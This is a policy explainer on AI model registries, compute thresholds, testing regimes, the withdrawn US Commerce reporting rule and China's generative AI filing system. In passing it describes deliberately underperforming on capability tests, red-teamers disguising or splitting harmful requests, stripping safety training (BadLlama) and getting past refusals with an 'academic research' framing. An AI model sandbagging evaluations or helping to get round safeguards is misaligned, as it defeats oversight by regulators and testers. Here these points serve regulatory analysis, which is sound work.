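# Registering and Assessing General-Purpose AI Built by Private Companies

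## What it means to register, assess and support a general-purpose AI system

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks because its developer trained it on broad data, and that other firms can build into many products. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Private companies build the most capable models, and for most of the technology's history those companies alone decided what to tell the public about them.

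Governments now try to register, assess and support general-purpose AI systems. Registering means keeping an official record of who has built which systems. Assessing means testing what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Supporting means giving technical help to those who build AI or depend on it, such as telling a developer how testers got past its safeguards. These activities depend on each other, since an authority cannot test a model it does not know about, and a register of names alone does not show which models should be tested.

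McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) argue for a register in *AI Model Registries*. They point out that makers of food, drugs, chemicals and products containing nuclear material already report to public authorities, while governments in 2024 had to rely on what AI developers volunteered. One practical benefit is that a company that registers must name an agent who accepts court papers, so a regulator that wants to take it to court knows whom to serve. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) are more reserved in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. A register costs money to run and enforce, and they see the clearest benefit where the information informs a decision that the government has to make.

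### Registration, notification, filing and licensing

These four legal instruments have similar names but differ in what an authority can do when a developer stays silent or a model looks dangerous.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | If the developer stays silent | If the model looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Give the authority its identity and set details of itself or its model | The authority can penalise the failure, once it learns of it | The authority needs some other legal power to stop the model |
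| Notification | Tell the authority that a stated event has happened, such as a model crossing a threshold | The authority can penalise the missing notice if it can show that the event happened | The notice may trigger further duties, but does not itself hold up release |
| Filing (China) | Submit documents and test results, and wait for acceptance | The provider may not launch to the public | The authority can withhold acceptance |
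| Licensing | Obtain permission before release | Release is unlawful | The authority can refuse or withdraw permission |

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act is a clear example of registration. Anyone who agrees to act for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days, and before starting any work the Act covers. A wilful violation can lead to up to five years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both.

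Such penalties deter only if someone imposes them. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to post their results in a federal database, and late reporting can cost them thousands of dollars a day. Yet a study that Guha and colleagues cite found almost 55 percent of a sample of trials in violation, and officials had avoided punishing anyone. Registration can still change conduct. Guha and colleagues also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. But an authority that wants complete entries has to pay for staff to chase the missing ones.

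Licensing gives an authority much more control. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on regulation, describes it as a "go or don't go" process, in which approval comes before the activity begins. Inspection and enforcement usually come later. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* says a licensing scheme for AI would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria or standards for tests before sale, which would take months or years to establish. It also says licensing could entrench the few companies rich enough to comply. The OECD would reserve strict conditions for high-risk activities that authorities cannot manage after the fact. Publishing a model's parameters for download is at least one AI activity that is hard to manage afterwards, because nobody can recall the copies. Whether the risk is high enough to justify licensing depends on the model.

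Official names are a poor guide to what kind of instrument a law creates. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs the costs and benefits of each product's use before approving it, so Guha and colleagues treat the scheme as licensing in practice. China's filing scheme is also close to the line between registration and licensing. The label matters politically too. A US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary sharing of the most advanced models with federal evaluators, and the Hoover Institution notes that the order prohibits reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

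### Models, systems, services and companies

An authority must also decide what each entry describes. A model consists of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. A system is a model plus the software, tools, instructions and safeguards through which people use it. A service is a system that a provider runs for its users, such as a chatbot on a website. The developer is the company that trained the model, and often a different company sells the product.

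Suppose a bank's help desk, a hospital's note-taking tool and a programmer's assistant all send their requests to one model. A register of products would list each tool separately, however many there were, and might not show that a single flaw in the model could affect all of them. A register of models would have one entry and no information about the hospital. A register of companies would give the authority a contact but little else. Guha and colleagues argue on practical grounds for naming the model, because a regulator can learn from incident reports only if it can tell when two reports concern the same model.

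Governments have used different criteria to decide what to register. The research group Convergence Analysis (2024) found that China selected algorithms by their capacity to sway public opinion or mobilise people, the EU's database selected AI systems by high-risk use, and the United States selected models by the computing power used to build them. Each approach makes it hard to decide where to draw the line. A register based on use has to separate AI from older software, such as the programs that have long helped doctors reach decisions. A register of models has to exclude the many trivial ones. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, held more than 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote.

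### Training compute as a threshold

To pick out the few models that merit attention, several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nine times the 10^25 threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and just under the 10^26 threshold in California and New York law.

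Compute thresholds are appealing largely because they are convenient. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that they can easily, if imperfectly, identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. A developer can estimate how much compute training will use before it begins, when there is no model to test. Compute also tracks capability to some extent. McKernon and colleagues list compute, model size and the quantity of training data as useful proxies for capability, and point to scaling laws, the observed relationships between these quantities and performance.

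The main weakness is that compute measures what went into a model and is only a weak indicator of what the model can do. Guha and colleagues cite research in which better algorithmic choices gave smaller models some capabilities of leading ones. A regulator might therefore have to keep lowering a size threshold, covering more models each time. Models can also gain capabilities after training, for instance when a developer lets them use more computation on each answer.

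Companies can also design around a threshold. After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower chips that fell below the limit. Guha and colleagues leave open whether such behaviour is a failure, because a company that avoids the threshold by building something less risky has done what the regulator wanted.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses compute as an initial filter for regulation and considers alternatives, including risk estimates and capability tests. A filter only selects which models to test.

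### How testers examine capabilities and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do for a user who gets its full cooperation. Testers choose a type of harm, such as breaking into a computer network, and divide it into tasks whose results they can check. They give the model the tools that a skilled user would have, run each task several times and count the successes. Then they compare the score with what people achieve without the model.

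That comparison can change the conclusion. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots could help someone cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four pathogens and explained ways to obtain them, which the researchers took as a serious warning. Guha and colleagues then browsed Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers. Their check covers only the chatbots of 2023, so it doesn't show that later models add no danger. It does show that a test without a baseline cannot separate the danger a model adds from information that was already public.

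Low scores on capability tests need particular care, because the testers may have prompted the model badly, or a developer trying to escape a legal duty may have altered the model to fail the test while keeping the ability. High scores can also mislead if the test questions were in the training data. McKernon and colleagues thought capability tests were the ideal basis for deciding which models belong on a register, but they judged the tests available in 2024 inadequate and used proxies such as compute instead.

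A safeguard test keeps the harmful request fixed and measures how hard it is to make the system comply. The safeguards may include training that makes the model refuse, filters that screen questions and answers, and monitoring of users' accounts. Testers act as attackers, which is called red-teaming. They disguise the request or split it into harmless-looking parts, and record how often they succeed and how much effort it takes. The result applies only to that system with those safeguards, so a second company that put the same model behind weaker filters would need its own test.

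Lawmakers can demand testing in general terms, by requiring that systems be safe and secure, or they can prescribe a testing protocol. Prescriptive rules are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mainly with principles and becoming more specific over time. It assumes that safety practices are still young and that developers are best placed to improve them. This approach depends on close oversight by regulators, who, according to the paper, lack expertise and urgently need to acquire it.

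### Updates and forms of release

A test describes a model at one moment, and developers usually change the model afterwards. They may train it further, which alters its parameters, or connect new tools, such as a web browser, so that the same parameters can do more. They may also change the standing instructions that steer its answers, or change its safeguards, which alters what users can obtain from it even if its abilities stay the same. Guha and colleagues warn that further training, better prompting and added tools can raise performance substantially, so a regulator may decide that a model falls below a capability threshold and discover later that it does not. The compute total hardly changes, because a short round of further training adds little to it and new tools, instructions or safeguards need not add anything.

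The form of release determines who can make these changes. In a hosted service, the model runs on computers the provider controls and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can update or withdraw it for everyone at once. A restricted release works similarly but is open only to chosen customers or testers. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can retrain it or remove its safeguards. With internal use, the model stays inside the company, which may never release it. Some researchers want licences for developing advanced models as well as for releasing them, partly because a company could profit from a powerful model it never releases, and partly because someone could steal one.

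### The medical device register

The United States has had a register of medical devices for decades, which illustrates what an inventory can do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical products, explains in *Device Registration and Listing* that companies that make or distribute devices for the US market must register their premises every year and generally list the devices they make there. The agency then knows where devices come from, which helps it respond to public health emergencies. Registration is not approval, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) a company that uses its registration to suggest otherwise is guilty of misbranding. Riskier devices need separate authorisation before sale, so the US has both an inventory and a form of licensing.

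FDA's *Unique Device Identification System* (2013) added a common way to identify medical devices. Most devices must carry a code on the label, and the labeler, usually the manufacturer, must enter product information in a central database. A fixed part of the code identifies the labeler and the version or model, and a variable part can give the batch, the serial number, or the date of manufacture or expiry. A hospital with a faulty pump can therefore report which pump it has, and the agency can match that report with others.

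The Code of Federal Regulations' *Unique Device Identification* also requires a labeler to assign a new identifier when a change to a device produces a new version. A version or model includes all devices whose specifications, performance, size and composition stay within limits that the labeler sets. The labeler may not reuse the old identifier for another device. A company that relabels a device must assign a new identifier and keep a record linking it to the previous one. The FDA separately requires a new safety review for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and generally leaves minor changes to the manufacturer.

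Parts of this would work well for AI. The relabelling rule would suit a company that retrains an open-weights model and sells it under a new name, because the record would link back to the original. The idea of a version is harder to apply. Pumps leave the factory with a fixed composition, and two with the same identifier behave alike within known limits. A hosted model can change overnight while keeping the same name, and two products with identical parameters can behave differently because their instructions or tools differ. Limits on performance are also hard to write for a product with open-ended uses, and the device rules leave that task to the labeler.

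The device rules also centre on goods for sale. The Code of Federal Regulations excludes transfers between establishments of the same company from its definition of commercial distribution. That exclusion makes sense for a pump in a warehouse, but an AI model can do consequential work without leaving the company that built it.

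## The proposal for a national registry and the US reporting rule withdrawn in 2025

In July 2023, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments require developers to register the largest generative models. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published the essay, and Tim O'Reilly founded a technology publisher. The three observed that only the companies training these models knew what they were building and which safety tests they ran, and that each company could only guess about its rivals. They thought it undemocratic to leave that knowledge only with executives who answer to shareholders.

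Under their plan, a government would set a threshold based on size and capability, near or slightly above OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers of models above it would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the training files. The authors suggested that a secure office in the US Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register, and that existing laws might allow a start without new legislation. Nobody could lawfully deploy an unregistered model or use its services. A developer that filed deceptive or inadequate information could lose its registration.

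That penalty makes the scheme stronger than plain registration. If nobody may use an unregistered model, removing a model from the register takes it off the market, much as withdrawing a licence would. The grounds for removal are narrower, though, because the office could remove a model if its developer had hidden something, but not merely because the model was dangerous.

Hadfield and colleagues expected most registrants to be harmless. They argued that a company that avoided such a light duty would show that it deserved a closer look. Evaders do not appear in the register, so somebody has to notice that they are missing. Hadfield and colleagues expected customers and suppliers to do this by asking developers for proof of registration.

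### The full design

McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, worked with Cuéllar and O'Reilly to develop the idea into a detailed design in September 2024. Governments would use the registry to monitor what leading models can do, identify which models a given law covers, and write narrower laws based on evidence. Running it would also build technical expertise among officials, so the authors want a government agency to do the work itself. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft as warnings against outsourcing.

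A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions, for which the authors give example figures:

- The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- The developer trained it on at least 10^14 tokens.
- It uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time. Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so this number can be far below the total.
- The developer used at least 10^23 FLOP, and either trained the model mainly on data from a high-risk field or someone has shown that it makes entry to such a field easier. The fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons and toxicity, biology, cybersecurity, and the ability of an AI to copy or improve itself.

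Having several conditions brings in models that a compute threshold alone would miss. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 100 billion parameters and 10^14 tokens of data needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the compute threshold, but it would qualify on data alone. The condition for high-risk fields starts at a thousandth of the main compute threshold, so a mid-sized general-purpose model would have to register once a tester showed that it made cyber-attacks easier for beginners. As ordinary models get better at hacking, this condition could add more entries than the other three.

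The registry proposal used figures chosen to exclude every model deployed before January 2024, on the expectation that governments would keep revising them. It cites estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance level every eight or nine months. At eight months, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about an eighth of that in two years, well below the threshold.

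Each entry would contain the following information.

| Part of the entry | What the developer would report | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and version | Legal name, company number, address and emergency contact; a unique name for each version, its release date and whether it is still on the market | Revenue, ownership and major clients are possible additions |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can obtain the weights, training data or source code | Covers components as well as the whole model |
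| Size | Total parameters, and the average number active in use | Total accurate to within 10 percent |
| Training compute | All operations used in training, including later retraining and fine-tuning | Within 10 percent of an independent estimate |
| Training data | Number of tokens, and types from a list, such as text, human voices or genetic data | Within 5 percent; no source or copyright status |
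| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, unusual features, kinds of input and output | Too little detail for a rival to copy |
| Hardware | Total capacity of the computing clusters, and the name of any cloud provider | No locations or detailed inventory |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, training data, source code and personal data | No mandatory standard at first |
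| Tests | Methods and results of tests the developer has run, including successful attacks on safeguards | No particular test required |
| Function | The main purpose, other major uses found during development, and links to documentation | A few sentences of plain language |
| Monitoring after release | The safety indicators the developer watches, what triggers a response, and when it alerts the government | No direct government monitoring at first |

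If tests are optional, developers have an incentive to run fewer of them, because they will have fewer bad results to report. The proposal would make tests compulsory once better ones exist.

### When to register and when to update

Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it. McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier deadline, which would give officials more time to study each model. They decided against it because a developer cannot yet report final capabilities or total compute during training, and because many experimental models never leave the company. They accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it or its developers lose control of it during a test. In the longer term, they want governments to have some visibility into models during development too.

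Popular models often come in many versions. OpenAI's GPT-3 was originally eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the name later covered at least fifty. A full entry for each would create too much paperwork for the agency. McKernon and colleagues therefore borrow from drug regulation, where a manufacturer can file one application for several strengths of the same medicine. A developer could group similar models into a family and file complete information only for the most capable version on each measure, such as size, compute or data.

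A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's previous best by 20 percent on any of these measures, or by a similar margin on a test of a dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. If the largest model in a family took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the developer would report only the name of a version that took 2.3 × 10^26, while one that took 2.5 × 10^26 would need a full entry. A time limit would also apply, to allow for better algorithms, which the paper gives as three years in one place and two in another.

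Companies would have a reason to put all their models into one family. To discourage this, all models in a family would share the same security requirements and the same open or closed status, and a strict rule triggered by one version would apply to all of them. If each new version is always compared with the latest best version, a company could still double a model's training compute through five successive increases of 15 percent without ever triggering a full entry.

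Developers would also have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year, which would limit how long such growth could go unrecorded. According to the proposal, quarterly updates would put constant pressure on companies for little extra safety information, and yearly ones would leave entries out of date. Whether six months is short enough depends on how often developers release new versions.

### Making customers check

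The main method of enforcement would be to require any business that uses a model above the threshold to verify that the developer had registered it. McKernon and colleagues compare this with the rules that require banks to verify who their customers are and US pharmacies to check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug. The register would be secret, but anyone could search it to see whether a particular model was there. Developers would also receive a digital certificate and a logo to display.

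Buyers may take the logo as proof that officials have found the model safe, so an AI register would need an equivalent of the misbranding rule for medical devices.

Customers who used unregistered models would face fines, which for large organisations would rise with turnover and the scale of use. The authors don't think prosecuting individual chatbot users is worthwhile. They expect the duty to work best between businesses, where a phone maker or search company would refuse to buy a model until the developer guaranteed that it was registered.

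Developers would also face fines, either a share of annual turnover or a fixed amount for each day of delay. McKernon and colleagues prefer a share of turnover because a fixed sum that would ruin a small team might be negligible for a large company. They do not name a percentage but cite the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 percent. At that rate, a company with annual turnover of $500 million could owe up to $20 million.

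This should work reasonably well for hosted models from large vendors. A bank negotiating a contract can ask for the model's registration number, look it up, and make the vendor promise that the information is correct. The bank has more difficulty when a model is missing from the register, because the developer may have broken the law or the model may be too small to qualify. The bank cannot measure training compute itself, so it has to rely on the vendor's promise.

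With open weights, there may be no vendor to make that promise. A hospital that downloads a model can search the registry for its name, but people often retrain open models and share them under new names. The design counts all the compute used since training began, so, read literally, it would require someone who made a small change to a very large model to register the result, perhaps without knowing the original figures. A relabelling rule like the one for medical devices would make the hospital's check easier.

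People may also modify a model so that its original entry no longer describes the version they run. McKernon and colleagues cite BadLlama, a project in which researchers easily removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2. If an authority deregistered such a model, hospitals and banks would probably stop using it, but a criminal running a copy on a private computer would have no reason to check the register.

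A government could enforce registration even for models hosted abroad. It might be unable to fine a developer with no assets in the country, but it could fine the developer's local customers, so a developer that wanted those customers would have to register. The proposal also suggests that countries recognise each other's registrations, so that developers do not have to file the same information many times.

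The scheme is weakest when a foreign company releases its model's weights for free. Such a company may earn little from local users and so have little reason to register, especially if registering means describing its security to another country's government. If it refused, businesses would have to stop using the model, and the authority would still know almost nothing about it.

### Objections to a register

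Companies worry that a register would gather their secrets in one place. A rival could use details of a model's design to catch up, and a criminal could use test results to defeat its safeguards. McKernon and colleagues take this concern seriously, citing the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office and a break-in by a nun and two pacifists, who spent several hours inside a site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar concern about Executive Order 14409, a later, voluntary federal scheme, because concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

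The proposal would keep dangerous details out of the registry. The government would not hold the models, know where the computers are or receive enough information to copy an architecture, and only approved officials could read the entries. These limits would considerably reduce the damage from a breach. But an entry would still describe a company's defences and list successful attacks on its safeguards, the parts a hacker would most want. The agency could reduce the risk further by inspecting the full attack records at the developer's premises and storing only a summary.

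Another objection is that reporting takes time away from research. McKernon and colleagues answer that most of the information already exists, that their proposal requires no new tests, and that a high threshold spares small companies. This answer is convincing while only a few rich companies train models above the threshold. It would be less convincing if the condition for high-risk fields also covered academic biology groups, which may have no compliance staff.

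Critics also suspect that registration would lead to licensing. McKernon and colleagues say they do not intend registration as a "foot in the door", and they argue against licensing while safety standards are immature. Yet they list licensing, restricted access and mandatory off switches among the policies a register could make possible. Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" towards licensing where policymakers see a need for it. The critics are therefore right that a register makes licensing easier, but a legislature would still have to choose licensing, and could use the register's information to conclude that it was unnecessary.

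### The 2023 executive order and the Commerce rule

The United States came closest to such a register through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order initially set the reporting threshold at 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

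The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce therefore had to connect AI reporting with defence. It reasoned that makers of aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing them, whether they worked reliably and how well companies protected them. It also wanted to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

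On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September, it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required regular reports. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was in charge of the rule, said the information would be vital for ensuring that AI met stringent standards of safety and reliability. The rule set no such standards, so the reports could at most have shown officials where a model fell short.

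Reporting would have worked as follows. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out or planned to begin, within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover:

- current and planned training, and the measures that protect it from attack
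- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how they protect them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company did in response
- anything else relevant to the model's safety or to national security.

A company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that each quarter, but could stop after seven confirmations in a row.

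The same process would apply to clusters with fast internal connections and a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Reporting clusters would give the government a second way to find large training projects, because officials could question a company that owned an enormous cluster but reported no training.

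This rule differed from the proposed register in several ways. It would have applied during planning and training, so it would have covered models that a company never released. It would not have required customers to check that a model had been reported, or let the public search the reports. It would also have applied only to American citizens, residents and organisations, and to people located in the United States. A foreign company training a model abroad would have had nothing to report, even if millions of Americans used the model.

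Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total and gave no cost in dollars. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. This is a small burden for a company that can pay for such a training run, although the estimate is Commerce's own and it could have added more questions later.

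Commenters disagreed about whether the rule went too far. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that compute thresholds could miss highly capable models and burden open-source projects. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, asked for more information, with companies reporting unexpected behaviour within a week of discovering it and handing over raw data from red-team tests. More frequent reports would help officials react to a sudden change, but raw attack data would make the government's files more attractive to thieves.

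*Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, noted that the reports would also give the government early notice of work it might want to keep from China. Under the Defense Production Act, a wilful failure to comply can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An executive might fear prison, but the fine is small for companies of this size and trivial compared with one set as a share of turnover.

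### How the rule ended

AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, still described the rule as a proposal in November 2024. Commerce had not finalized it when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and rescinded Executive Order 14110 the same day. According to the Congressional Research Service, he did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a group of earlier orders. The AI order had lasted less than 15 months, and its rescission ended the instruction for Commerce to collect the reports.

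The reporting scheme ended because the new president did not want it, although the Defense Production Act, which had supported it, had not changed. Executive authority had allowed Commerce to survey companies within three months of the order, without waiting for Congress, but it also allowed the next president to end the work with a signature.

Finishing the reporting rule sooner might not have saved it. On 15 January 2025, Commerce issued a separate interim final rule that tightened export controls on advanced chips and added controls on the weights of some closed models. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the department announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the export rule, two days before companies had to comply with some of its requirements. Officials had instructions not to enforce it, although the formal notice of rescission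 had not yet appeared.

Such reversals especially harm a register because much of its value comes from continuous records and experienced staff. If reporting stops for two years, officials cannot easily reconstruct what companies trained in the meantime, and the people who knew how to read the entries may have left. A statute protects a register better, since a new president or governor cannot repeal it alone, and New York has since put a registration duty into law. Even with a statute, a register needs money and officials willing to enforce the rules. Officials have neglected to impose the penalties for missing clinical trial results, for example.

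## China's filing system for public AI services

Since 2022 China has required companies to register certain algorithms with the government. Since 2023 it has also required a stricter filing for generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs both schemes. They cover services that reach the public, whereas the reporting rule that the United States withdrew in 2025 covered models that companies were training or planning to train. The generative AI filing is also stricter at release than the US rule was, because a provider must wait for CAC to accept its filing before launching.

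### The algorithm register

The register comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, the rules cover five kinds of algorithm: those that generate content, push personalised items such as news, rank items, filter search results, or make scheduling decisions such as which courier gets a job.

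A provider has to file only if its service has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", which roughly means it could influence what many people think or do. Within ten working days of launch, the provider submits its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise takes that deadline as a sign that officials first intended simple registration after release.

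In January 2023, a second set of rules extended the register to "deep synthesis", an official term that largely overlaps with generative AI. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) write in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the duty to register falls both on companies that offer such a service and on companies that supply the technology behind it. One model can therefore appear twice. Baidu filed its ERNIE model as a service provider for its public app and website, and again as a technology supplier for its business products.

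### Who must file a generative AI service

China's current rules for generative AI, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface that other companies' software can call. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and submit a filing.

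The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank's internal coding assistant, for example, needs no filing. The Measures contain no threshold for training compute, so a small public chatbot can need a filing when a much larger model that a laboratory uses only internally does not.

It is unclear who counts as "the public". Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials read the term broadly and may apply it to some products meant only for business customers.

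The text of the 2023 rules only repeats the duties of 2022, but in practice CAC built a second, much more demanding procedure, which Chinese lawyers call large-model filing. Bit Wise reviewed official documents and interviewed lawyers who had guided companies through it between April and June 2024. The lawyers described the older algorithm filing as largely a formality and the new one as repeated testing by the authorities. They contradicted each other on some details, such as whether the company or CAC starts the process, and said that practice kept changing.

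### How a filing proceeds

A company usually begins with the algorithm register. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local firms, lists four documents for this stage: a signed commitment, an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and the text to be published.

For the large-model filing, the company prepares a longer set of documents for the provincial CAC office:

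- a report on its own safety assessment
- the service agreement that users accept
- the rules its staff follow when they label training data
- its list of blocked keywords
- the questions it used to test the model.

The company also creates test accounts so that officials can try the model before the public does. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that CAC pays outside agencies to run these tests, but the lawyers didn't know which ones. CAC does not publish its questions or pass marks. If officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and officials test it again, sometimes several times. The provincial office passes the filing up to the national CAC, which gives each accepted service a number and publishes it.

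### The provider's own tests

The company's own assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full text. The standard builds on TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. It has a higher official status than the earlier document but does not formally repeal it. Some of the companies that assess themselves under the standard helped to draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

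The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and illegal content, such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as breach of copyright, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation or loss of privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

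| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample of no fixed size | At most 5 percent illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data for each type | At least 98 percent acceptable |
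| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 percent free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90 percent free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses at most 5 percent |

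A model can give up to 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The question bank must hold at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others, for a minimum of 850 questions on political and discrimination risks and 280 on the remaining three groups.

The final test in the table stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive, because officials want chatbots to discuss Chinese history in an acceptable way. The model may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 questions, which must cover China's political system, history, culture and national heroes, as well as subjects such as gender and health.

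Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and update it at least once a week. They update the question banks at least monthly. Changing the questions lets the tests follow changes in what officials consider sensitive, but it also makes it hard to compare two companies' scores, or one company's scores from different months.

A company writes its own test questions, runs the tests and grades the answers. It may hire an outside tester, but *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's analysis of the 2024 draft, cites industry insiders who said that almost no company did. The draft also did not require red-teaming, so a model could pass by refusing direct questions about a banned subject, even if it answered them when a user said they were for academic research.

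An anonymous technology worker cited by Bit Wise argued that companies could also train on forbidden data and conceal it. CSET, in the introduction to its translation, likewise doubts whether officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

The authority's own tests partly make up for this. A company that invents its results still has to give officials an account they can use to test the model, and they will probably notice if it behaves badly. False claims about training data are harder to catch, because officials see only the finished model's answers, but the Interim Measures let inspectors demand an explanation of where the data came from and how the algorithm works.

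The standard is officially a recommendation, but companies have good reason to treat its figures as a minimum. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells help with these filings, said provincial offices often asked for more. It advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent instead of the draft's 95.

### Whether filing is a licence

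Two specialists on Chinese AI policy, both quoted by Bit Wise, disagree about how closely the filing system resembles licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that many companies only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, instead of obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators made registration work more like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

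The evidence on large-model filing favours Sheehan's view. CAC can test a public service before launch and keep it offline indefinitely. The law still distinguishes filing from an administrative permit, since the Interim Measures deal separately with services that need such a permit under other laws. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. But a company that keeps adjusting its model may therefore have no formal refusal to challenge, and CAC publishes only successful filings.

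### Products that use a filed model

A company can use a lighter procedure if its product directly calls a model that someone else has already filed. Chinese officials call this registration, and local CAC offices handle it. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, the paperwork is shorter and relies on the original model's filing.

AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, says that a company needs the full procedure if it develops, fine-tunes or independently runs a model. A travel agency that sends customers' questions to Baidu's filed model could therefore use the lighter procedure. If the agency instead downloaded a model, retrained it on holiday bookings and ran it on its own servers, it would need the full procedure.

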